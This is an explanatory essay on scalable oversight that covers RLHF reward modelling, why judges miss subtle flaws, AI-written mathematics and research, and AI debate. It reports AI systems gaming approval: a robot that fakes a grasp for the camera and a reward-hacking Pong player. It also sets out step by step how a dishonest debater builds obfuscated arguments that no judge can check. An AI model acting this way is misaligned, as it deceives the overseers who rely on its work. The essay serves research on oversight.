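# Why human judges struggle to evaluate complex work, and how subtle flaws escape them

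## How human judgement becomes a training signal

Developers train AI systems such as chatbots partly on human opinion, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People record which of a system's outputs they think are better, and training adjusts the system to produce more of the kind they preferred. The method appeals to developers because most of what people want from an assistant is hard to write down as a formula but fairly easy to recognise.

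Human judgement becomes an unreliable training signal when people cannot recognise good work. The parts of long or technical work often depend on one another, so a reader who checks them one at a time can approve an answer with a serious mistake in it. Training then rewards the mistake along with the rest of the answer. Research on supervising systems whose work people cannot reliably judge unaided is called scalable oversight.

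Suppose a hospital asks a language model for a plan to move its prescriptions to new software, and the model writes one in 12 parts. Part 4 keeps the nightly backups under the old drug codes. Part 9 reassigns those codes, so that a number that used to stand for a blood thinner now stands for an antibiotic. Each part is sound on its own, since it is sensible to leave backups in their original form and to tidy the code list while the data are being moved. But if anyone restores a backup after the move, the new software will read the old numbers with their new meanings and attach prescriptions to the wrong drugs. The hospital might not find out for months, because the flaw has no effect until some other failure makes someone restore a backup.

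The judge is the person who decides how good the plan is. In training, this is probably a contractor working through a queue of such plans, with perhaps twenty minutes for each. The clash between parts 4 and 9 is a subtle flaw, meaning one that matters to the quality of the work but that this judge is unlikely to notice under these conditions.

### From verdicts to a reward

OpenAI's InstructGPT models show how the procedure works for language. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers by hand. The team then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts, which produced a starting model that at least attempted what the user had asked for.

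Then came the comparisons. For each prompt in a set of about 33,000, a contractor saw between four and nine answers and ranked them. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise verdicts, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The team used these verdicts to train a second network, the reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. The fit assumes that the difference between two scores fixes the chance that a judge prefers one answer to the other:

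P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) is the reward model's score for answer A. Equal scores mean even odds, a lead of 1 means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of 3 means 95%. For every pair in the data, training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the judge's verdict, so the scores shift to make the recorded verdicts as likely as possible. The formula includes only the verdict and not the reasons for it, so a judge who traced every drug code through the plan and a judge who liked the headings supply the same data if they pick the same answer.

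The last stage needs no new verdicts. The model answers prompts from a further set of about 31,000, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In its basic form, the quantity to maximise is

r(answer) − β · log(p_new(answer) / p_start(answer))

where p_new and p_start are the probabilities of that answer under the model in training and under the starting model. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting point, and β sets its weight. Ouyang and colleagues included it to limit over-optimisation, in which a model arrives at answers that score well for reasons no judge ever endorsed. Developers can then collect fresh comparisons on the new model's answers and go round again.

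Suppose a judge compares two versions of the hospital plan. Plan A is clear and well organised but contains the clash. Plan B converts the backups to the new codes, which adds a section of dull technical detail, and it reads a little worse. The judge prefers A. When the developers fit the reward model, that verdict raises A's score relative to B's, and reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to write plans like A. Nobody checks at any stage whether a restored backup would work. One verdict among tens of thousands moves the reward very little, and mistakes in random directions tend to cancel, so the greater concern is a flaw that most judges miss.

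Approval can still be a useful signal. The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where an answer should contain only information from the supplied text, the InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Contractors did the counting, though, so both figures leave out any fabrications they missed.

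RLHF is no longer the only method used in this kind of training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as one component of post-training, the set of techniques that make a language model useful for later tasks. A newer component is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, used in domains where answers can be checked automatically. Other methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. A statistical survey with the same main title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), still gives the three-stage procedure as the typical one for modern language models. These changes do little for the hospital plan, because a migration plan can't be checked automatically and methods without a reward model still learn from the same human judgements.

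### True quality, approval and predicted approval

Training on human judgement involves three quantities that are easily confused. The true quality of a piece of work is how good it is by the standard the judge would apply with unlimited time, knowledge and information. Approval is the verdict or score the judge gives under real conditions. Predicted approval is the reward model's output, and it is the only one of the three that the reinforcement learning stage uses. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes a fundamental problem with this arrangement: the reward model learns from approval and has no access to a ground truth about what is desirable, so training can exploit any difference between the two.

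The hospital plan is poor, but the judge approved of it, and the reward model correctly predicted that approval. All of the error comes from the gap between the plan's true quality and the judge's approval, so a reward model that predicted approval more accurately would reproduce the error more faithfully.

The reward model can also mispredict what judges would approve of. For example, after training on many comparisons in which judges preferred plans with numbered parts, it might give a high score to 12 numbered parts of nonsense, which any judge would immediately reject. The remedy is to have a judge evaluate that plan, then retrain the reward model with the verdict included.

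The InstructGPT figures suggest that a reward model can match a judge's preferences about as often as another judge does. Contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the preferences of contractors whose data they were trained on, and 69.6% of those of other contractors. These figures don't measure how often the contractors were right. If every contractor missed the clash between parts 4 and 9, they would agree about the plan, and the reward model could predict their preferences without error. OpenAI hired a second group of contractors without the screening test that the first group had passed, and they agreed with one another more often (77.3%), which is a reason not to treat agreement as a measure of skill.

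A judge's approval can differ from true quality even when the judge is careful. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors had not written the prompts and had to guess from the text what the user wanted. OpenAI also changed its instructions, asking contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". Even a faultless contractor therefore produced training data by a somewhat different standard from the one OpenAI later used to assess the result.

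### How the problem arose

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave "scalable oversight" its name, listing it among five practical research problems and explaining it with an imaginary robot that cleans an office. Ideally, the robot's reward would depend on how happy the user would be after inspecting the office in detail for a few hours. Users can't do that for every training example, so training has to rely on signals that take less time to collect, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office or whether there is visible dirt on the floor. A robot that hides the mess under a rug would score well on these signals, even though the user would be unhappy after a detailed inspection.

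Amodei and colleagues saw the problem mainly as a shortage of human time. In their account, a person can reach the right verdict, but not very often. Their main proposal was therefore to let the system see its true reward on a small fraction of occasions and learn which easily obtained signals predict that reward, and when they stop predicting it. This proposal depends heavily on the assumption that a few hours of inspection would be enough to reach the right verdict.

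A year later, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) greatly reduced the human effort required in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Judges watched pairs of one- or two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari video game and picked the better clip, typically in three to five seconds. A reward model fitted to these choices then scored the system's behaviour, so people had to give feedback on less than 1% of its interactions with its environment. About 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of one person's time, were enough to train a simulated robot to do backflips. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes the backflip as simple to judge but challenging to specify, which is the ideal case for the method.

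The same project also failed in different ways. In one variant, the team fitted the reward model only to comparisons from the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never scored, repeating the same rally endlessly. Anyone watching could see that this was bad play, so the fault lay in the reward model's prediction of approval. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback during training. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, reproduce a starker case from later work on Atari games, in which researchers froze a reward model and trained a new player against it. The predicted score rose during training while the real game score fell sharply.

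OpenAI's announcement describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but ended up placing its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The judges saw the scene from a single angle, and the post *When Your AIs Deceive You* explains that they could not tell a real grasp from an apparent one from there. The robot did not need to intend to deceive them, because the position won approval and training made it more common. Fresh feedback would not have helped, since more comparisons through the same camera would only have confirmed the reward.

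Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that a judge answers at random. Random errors average out over many comparisons, but the camera angle caused a systematic error because it repeatedly misled judges in the same direction. OpenAI solved the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene so that judges could estimate depth, which was possible only because someone had already worked out what the judges were missing. The case is slight evidence, since OpenAI shows one animation and gives no figures for how often this happened. It does establish that training on approval can produce behaviour that only looks successful, even on a task that is easy to judge from the right angle.

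In the same experiments, the standard versions of the simulated robotics tasks subtract points for large torques, the turning forces at the robot's joints. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because a judge cannot see torque in a video. That was reasonable in an experiment about learning from what people can see, but a hospital cannot remove backups from a task just because a judge cannot see them.

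In 2018 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published three proposals that started from hard-to-judge tasks. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) sorted tasks by where a training signal could come from. An algorithm can tell who won a game of Go, and a person can tell whether a car is being driven well. They thought neither could adequately judge the design of a transit system or the security management of a large computer network, and they called such tasks "beyond human scale". They warned that a system trained to maximise users' reported satisfaction might maintain fraudulent appearances. Their method, iterated amplification, builds an answer to a large question from answers to smaller ones. They tested it on five toy problems with a hand-written program in place of the human, so the results don't show how well people would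 do.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes three levels of task difficulty. People can demonstrate some tasks. They cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can judge them by watching. For harder questions, even a fully explained answer may have "a flaw that is too subtle for the human to detect". The paper proposes having two AI systems argue these questions in front of a human judge.

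Leike and colleagues suggested a different kind of help, in which assistants trained on easier tasks support the person evaluating a harder one. Someone judging a novel, for instance, would get a plot summary and a grammar check. They stated that their approach assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. The hospital plan satisfies this assumption, since checking it is surely easier than writing it, but somebody still has to do the checking, and twenty minutes may not be enough.

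Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, later treated all three proposals as answers to the 2016 problem and warned that, without careful checking, a model might learn to give answers that look good but are systematically flawed. By then the emphasis was moving from the cost of human evaluation to people's ability to do it. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. More recently, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) framed the problem around tasks too complex for people to understand and verify directly.

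The change affects what a remedy has to achieve. When a correct verdict is only expensive, developers can pay for it on a small sample of work and train on that. But paying for more hours won't make verdicts reliable if no judge can reach a correct one however long they look. The flaw in the hospital plan is still only expensive to find, since a pharmacist and a database engineer working together could probably find it in an afternoon by following the drug codes from part to part.

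## What makes a task hard to judge

A task is hard to judge when a judge's approval under real conditions often differs from the quality of the work. The difficulty depends on the judge and the conditions as well as the task.

### Four sources of difficulty

The simplest obstacle is time. Anyone who can add can check a company's total expenses for the year, but nobody can add up 5,000 receipts in twenty minutes, so a judge with only that long looks at a few and trusts the rest. Professional reviewers also check selectively. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) notes that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, tells its reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line.

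A judge may also lack expertise. Someone who can't read Finnish can't tell whether a Finnish translation of a contract is accurate, even with both texts in front of them and extra time to study them.

In other cases the judge can't see the facts that matter. For example, a programming assistant might report that it ran all the tests and they passed, but the judge gets the report without the test log. Even an expert programmer with a week to study the report couldn't tell whether the tests ran.

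Finally, judges may have no agreed standard. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, according to Kirgis and colleagues, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Rushed or badly matched reviewers probably caused some of the disagreement, but the experiments found that about half of the variation in scores was subjective.

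These obstacles have different remedies. A shortage of time, knowledge or information can in principle be fixed by paying for more hours, hiring a specialist or handing over the log. A missing standard is a deeper problem, because two reviewers with unlimited time might still disagree about whether a paper is important, and then there is no single true quality for their approval to match. A model trained on their pooled verdicts learns something like an average of their tastes.

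Real tasks often combine several obstacles. The contractor judging the hospital plan is short of time, probably doesn't know how pharmacies reuse drug codes, and can't see how often the hospital restores a backup. Giving the contractor a full day with the plan would solve only the first problem.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute place tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task has clear evaluation criteria, so people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the correct answer. Their examples are proving a mathematical result and writing the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, so it is harder to specify what makes an answer good, and reasonable experts may disagree. Examples include deciding what a research paper implies and identifying objects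 in images.

A fuzzy task can still be very easy to judge. It is hard to write an exact rule for which arrangements of pixels show a bus, and there are borderline cases, such as an old bus converted into a house. But almost anyone can look at an ordinary street photograph and tell whether a model has correctly identified a bus in it, so tasks like this suit RLHF well.

Bowkis and colleagues worry about "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which they define as "tasks without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed". In their example, 19th-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, despite a lack of evidence. Physicists abandoned the idea only after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. They had plenty of expertise and decades to think,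 and polling more of them would presumably have given the same wrong answer.

Combining evidence is another task of this kind. Bowkis and colleagues consider assessments of whether an AI system is safe, which will probably draw on many studies that share methods and assumptions. Suppose five studies each suggest that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If the 20% is instead the chance that an assumption they all depend on is false, the chance that all five are wrong is 1 in 5. A judge who understands each study perfectly could still treat the errors as independent and be far too confident in the combined result.

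The definition leaves out tasks that are crisp but hard to judge. A clear criterion defines what counts as a correct answer, but applying it may take months. Bowkis and colleagues treat proving a result as a crisp task, yet they list compelling but false mathematical proofs among the errors that current models make.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

Many plans for supervising very capable systems rely on the idea that checking work is easier than producing it. The argument has four steps:

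1. For many tasks, checking a finished piece of work takes less skill and effort than producing it.
2. People can therefore reliably judge some work that they could not have produced.
3. Training on reliable verdicts improves a system's work by the judge's own standard.
4. So people can supervise systems that are better than they are, at least on those tasks.

The step from 1 to 2 needs more support than it usually gets. Premise 1 compares the effort of checking work with the effort of producing it, but premise 2 requires checking to take little enough effort for the judge to do it. A proof that takes ten years to find might take one year to check, which is much less work but still far more than a judge can do in an afternoon.

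Puzzles most clearly support the first premise. A hard Sudoku can take an hour to solve, but checking a completed grid takes a minute or two because you only have to look for repeated digits. Similarly, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, but recovering them from their product can be impractical.

Computer scientists have a formal version of this idea. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, where "quickly" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. "Does this Sudoku have a solution?" belongs to NP because a completed grid proves it does. Computer scientists have long conjectured that some NP problems cannot be solved quickly in this sense. The size of the gap between checking and solving is less certain than it was. In October 2026 OpenAI announced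 a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how slow the solving must be. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company released the model's output so that experts could study it.

Jan Leike, who led the 2018 reward-modelling proposal, has defended its assumption that evaluation is easier than production. Everyday life offers plenty of support, since people who can't cook can tell that a meal is bad, and people who couldn't build a phone can choose sensibly between two. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI* describes a supporting example from research, in which Ernest Ryu, a former mathematics professor, spent more than 40 hours on a 42-year-old open problem without success. He then solved it with ChatGPT in twelve hours over three evenings, catching the model's errors and steering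 it towards promising ideas. However, this is a single anecdote from an OpenAI researcher about an OpenAI product, and an expert did the checking.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued that verification is not, in general, easier than generation. Computer science has a case where verification is harder. Writing a program that eventually stops is easy, since a single line that prints "hello" will do, but Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

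The same reversal happens with ordinary products. A builder can leave the metal ties out of a wall in a few minutes, and once the plaster is on, a buyer may have to break the wall open to find out that they are missing. An honest builder just puts the ties in. People who make things can keep to methods they know are safe, whereas a judge has to deal with whatever they receive. In the hospital's case, a database engineer writing the plan could have converted the backups to the new codes as a matter of routine, without thinking about the clash, but a judge has to realise that such a clash is possible before looking for it.

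NP doesn't help much with hidden defects, because its definition guarantees a short proof only for a "yes" answer. If the question is whether a plan contains a flaw, pointing to the flaw proves that it does. But before approving the plan, a judge needs to know that it contains no flaw, and there is often no comparably short proof of that. Bare answers are also a problem for the first premise, because if a model answers a hard question with just "yes", checking the answer means working out the question again.

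Leike's argument is therefore strongest for tasks where a few stated requirements cover everything that matters and a judge can see from the work whether it meets them, as with a Sudoku or a backflip. Wentworth's is strongest where quality depends on the absence of flaws that nobody has listed in advance, as with secure software, sound buildings and most large plans. Many tasks contain some of each. A diner who couldn't cook a meal can still judge its taste, but not whether the kitchen stored the chicken safely.

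### OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts

Mathematics should be a good case for the view that checking is easier. In the same piece from The Decoder, OpenAI researcher Sebastian Bubeck argues that its problems are clearly stated and that nobody disputes whether a result is correct. OpenAI gave mathematicians much to check on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 manuscripts, most of them written by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company posed the model roughly 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting papers into 372 families of related results. On average, each result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

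About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof precisely enough for a computer to check every step. If the check succeeds, the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions, and no one has to search thousands of lines for a slip. This removes much of the difficulty caused by lack of time, and the check doesn't depend on how persuasive the proof sounds.

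A person still has to check that the computer verified the right thing. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, an explainer from a software firm, lists three gaps. The file may add assumptions beyond the standard ones. It may also take shortcuts, such as leaving a placeholder called "sorry" where part of a proof should be, and Lean then accepts anything that depends on the missing part. Mathematicians can find many of these problems with simple commands. The third gap is harder to close, because Lean confirms only that the proof establishes the statement written in Lean. It would also accept a proof of a slightly weaker statement, so someone who understands the subject has to decide whether the statement in Lean means the same as the famous conjecture in the paper's title.

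The written proof and the Lean proof can also differ. A month before the 722 manuscripts, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Hindustan Times, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the one in the paper. Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. But anyone who trusted the paper because of the Lean certificate was relying on a check of a different argument.

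Errors surfaced in the October collection within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). It also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims. The withdrawn papers came from a group without Lean proofs, according to the blogger thezvi in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI says an internal audit found the sign error, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's November article credits outside experts. That article also mentions further corrections to faults that had invalidated some papers' conclusions.

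Nobody knows how many errors remain. thezvi argues that the model's own checking must be fairly good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and they had found few. That is some evidence, but its strength depends on how many manuscripts people had read closely. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 from his own field and found only seven relevant and just one formally verified, Infobae reports. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the more than half that lack a Lean proof.

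Specialists take a long time to assess proofs without Lean certificates. In First Proof, an early 2026 test of AI systems on research-level problems, experts questioned some credible-looking solutions almost as soon as they became public, and Scientific American expected proper vetting to take days. Review went better for the most prominent result in the October collection, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which is an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. A person had edited the paper to make it easier to read. By 19 October the specialists who had reviewed it broadly agreed that it was correct, according to Infobae's *¿El mayor logro de la IA en matemática?* (2026).

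A proof may be correct even if nobody understands it. *Математика с ИИ ускорилась*, a column by Леви in Kommersant, describes a claim by Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, to have proved the full Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its library said they were fully confident that the code was correct, but no readable version exists, and mathematicians have started a project to write one. A judge who only needs to establish that the hypothesis is true has little to check, because the statement is short even though the proof is enormous. But the correctness of the code is almost no help in judging whether the proof gives mathematicians ideas they can use elsewhere.

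Lean can't determine whether a result is new either. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems from a well-known collection. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, explained that he marked a problem "open" when he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing solutions in papers he had missed, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts. A perfect proof checker would have accepted all ten. Judging whether a result is important is fuzzier still, so a single manuscript can involve both the crisp task of proving a theorem and the fuzzy one of deciding what it is worth.

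### Research that no program can check

Most research has no equivalent of Lean. Kirgis and colleagues studied how well AI agents, which carry out long tasks largely by themselves, could do such research, and their study also shows what it takes to judge the results. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, one question per agent. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and access to powerful processors. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. Both reviewers rejected the agents' work, giving scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

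One question concerned models that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical records. These models can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the old. The task was to design an alarm that uses the model's internal workings to detect harmful changes. The agent tried several internal signals, found none that worked well, and concluded that the model's internals offered no advantage. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto called this a "proof by example" fallacy, since the failure of a few signals doesn't show that all of them would fail. He also noticed that the paper's main text and an appendix described the test differently.

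A careful reader from another field might have caught both of those problems, but other objections needed specialist knowledge. The agent had also proposed an alarm that didn't use the model's internals. Nguyen recognised it as either exactly one earlier group's method or only part of another's, depending on which description was right. He also knew that the code for a rival method was public, so the agent had no obvious reason to compare against its own approximation of it. He agreed with the agent on one point, because he knew from experience that the signals it tried don't work. The agent's observations were sound, but the conclusion it drew from them was flawed.

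The other question was whether researchers can separate a language model's personality into traits and control each one by changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The agent chose five traits, including cheerfulness and formality, and measured each mainly by how often the model used words from a list for that trait. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute pointed out that this was potentially circular. Training a model on cheerful text will probably make it use more cheerful words, whether or not the training changes a personality trait.

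Africa's knowledge of the field also affected how he interpreted a negative result. The agent had tried and failed to produce certain harmful behaviours. Africa knew that these behaviours are difficult to produce, and he suspected that the agent's small, hand-written training sets were largely responsible for the failure. A reader without that knowledge could easily have taken the failure as a finding about personality traits. Africa also saw that the comparison lacked a standard control, a model trained on general instructions instead of on a trait.

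AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections while the agents were working. The agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance, although one outside tool did so for early drafts. The AI reviews listed the most damaging problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally serious, but Africa and Nguyen could tell which objections were fatal. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI systems may be better at judging research than at doing it, but they acknowledge that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

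That limitation also applies to the human verdicts. With no good paper in the sample, the study can't show how well the reviewers would separate good work from bad work that looks good. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own approaches. Nor were the papers especially well disguised as good work. Nguyen praised how thoroughly the paper he reviewed listed its limitations, and both reviewers complained that the writing was hard to follow.

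Africa and Nguyen worked under far better conditions than most judges. They were experts on the exact questions they had set and had spent months answering those questions themselves. Kirgis and colleagues say that grading in this depth takes days, which is partly why they studied only two papers. The reviewers' verdicts are good evidence about the two papers, but they don't show that people can judge work they could not have produced.

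## Whether a complex answer can be judged part by part

A contractor with twenty minutes for the hospital plan is far less prepared than Africa and Nguyen were, and will probably read it one part at a time. Several methods of supervising AI systems also rely on decomposition, which splits a judgement about a whole into judgements about its parts. This helps only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, and if the judgements about the parts determine the judgement about the whole.

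### How many checks a plan needs

Checking a 12-part plan one part at a time takes an hour if each part takes five minutes. A judge who does only this will miss a clash between parts 4 and 9 when each is sound on its own. To find such clashes, the judge has to compare all 66 pairs of parts, which takes another 5.5 hours at five minutes a pair.

Checking pairs may not be enough either. Suppose the plan also contains a table that staff can use to translate the old drug codes into the new ones, and part 11 deletes this table after 30 days. Restoring a backup then goes wrong only because part 4 keeps the old codes, part 9 reassigns them and part 11 deletes the table. Changing any one of these parts would remove the danger. To look for flaws like this, a judge would need 18.3 hours to check all 220 groups of three. Checking the single parts and the pairs as well would bring the total to almost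 25 hours, and the contractor has time for four checks.

A sensible judge would not make all 298 checks, since the nurses' training schedule doesn't affect the format of the backups. If only five parts involve the drug codes, the judge can compare all 10 pairs in 50 minutes. But the judge must first identify those five parts, and one of them might not mention the codes. The only instruction in part 4, for example, might be to leave existing backups as they are.

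One failed check is enough to reject the plan, but accepting it requires every relevant check to pass. A judge who compares four of the 66 pairs of parts at random has a 6% chance of comparing parts 4 and 9. If all four pairs are fine, the judge has learned very little about the other 62.

A long chain of reasoning can be unreliable even when each step is very likely to be right. Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 independent steps, each 99% likely to be right. The chance that all are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To be 90% sure of the conclusion, a judge would need each step to be about 99.9% likely to be right, and few people can tell 99% from 99.9% by reading. Almost every step is sound, so a judge who samples a few will probably be right to accept each one but much too confident in the conclusion.

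### Having two systems argue

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes one response, the research organisation Ought's proposal for "factored cognition", in which a person breaks a difficult task into subtasks that they can each solve in a manageable time. Iterated amplification has AI systems answer the smaller questions. Both methods make each piece of work easier, but a person or an AI system still has to do all the relevant pieces.

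Debate is an attempt to spare the judge from checking most parts of a complex answer. In the version Irving and colleagues proposed, two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which system said the most useful true things, and one system's win is the other's loss. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. One system, Alice, suggests Alaska, and the other, Bob, suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might change their mind after every statement, but never has to compare the beaches, the flights and the weather in February. The debate follows a single line of argument and ends when one side can say nothing more that would change the verdict.

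For the hospital, one system would defend the plan and the other would look for a flaw. The critic might say that restoring an old backup would make blood thinners show up as antibiotics. If the defender replies that staff can use the translation table, the critic can point to part 11. The judge then reads three parts together, which takes five minutes instead of 25 hours. Debate saves this time because the critic does the searching and the judge only has to confirm one failure.

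The saving can be even larger in theory. Irving and colleagues consider the task of counting the prime numbers up to a very large limit. Alice states the total, along with a count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the half counts must be wrong, and Bob picks out a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, and so on. With a limit of a trillion, about 40 rounds narrow the dispute to a single number. The judge checks that Alice's sums add up and whether that number is prime.

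Irving and colleagues proved that this kind of game can settle every problem in PSPACE if both sides play perfectly. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve using memory limited to some fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. It includes everything in NP and, most computer scientists believe, a great deal more. With perfect play, a judge who can check only short proofs could therefore supervise systems that solve far harder problems. But the theorem doesn't show that training will produce systems that play well. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on scalable oversight should centre on learning.

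In a small experiment in the original proposal, Irving and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. It got 59.4% right when the pixels were chosen at random. They then had two programs argue for different digits by revealing three pixels each, with the honest program always arguing for the correct digit. The classifier chose the honest program's digit on 88.9% of images, but this fell to 74.4% when the dishonest program didn't have to commit to a digit in advance. This shows that an opponent can make a weak judge more accurate, but the judge was a program and the debaters could not say anything misleading in words.

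Irving and colleagues base their argument on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they describe as an empirical matter. The claim depends on several assumptions, some about how the question divides into parts and some about the judge.

A complex answer can be judged part by part only if everyone can agree on how the truth of the parts determines the truth of the whole. In the prime number example, the judge only has to add up the parts. Irving and colleagues doubted that debate would work in general for questions that require weighing different lines of evidence, because a debate explores only one of them. They suggested that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated their confidence in it.

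A judge also has to get the last small part right, even if they don't understand the rest. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice claims that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The argument eventually narrows to a single inference, and the judge has to decide whether it follows without knowing what most of its terms mean. Irving and colleagues expect this to make readers uneasy. They also worry about belief bias, people's tendency to rate an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. And the judge has to accept that one refuted point loses the debate, even if the same debater made another, more moving point.

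Finally, the honest debater has to be able to find the flaw. The theorem assumes it can, because its debaters have unlimited computing power.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, reported tests of debate in which people played both the debaters and the judge. According to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the questions were mostly simple but counterintuitive physics problems. Dishonest debaters used several tricks, and the team found rules to counter many of them. For example, a debater might make a vague statement early on and later give it whichever meaning was convenient. With AI debaters, the fix is to save a copy of the system when it makes the statement. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant, and nothing said in the debate since then can affect the answer.

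They had no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater builds one as follows:

1. Start with an answer to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Find a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. It should sound like something an honest debater would say.
3. Argue that this claim is true and that it supports the answer.
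4. Defend the new claim in the same way, and repeat.

Eventually the debater either ends up defending something true or has collected many false claims to use as premises. With enough false premises, it is easy to argue for a false conclusion.

A version in formal logic shows why the error is hard to locate. Suppose a debater has to defend a false statement F. She picks a statement A that, as far as anyone can tell, is equally likely to be true or false, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, then "if A, then F" is false, because F is false. If A is false, then "A" is the false claim. She can then defend each claim with two more, built in a similar way so that only one of the four is false. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, of which 1,023 are true. Her opponent knows that F is false but doesn't know which claim to attack, and a judge who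 checks one at random has a 99.9% chance of finding nothing wrong.

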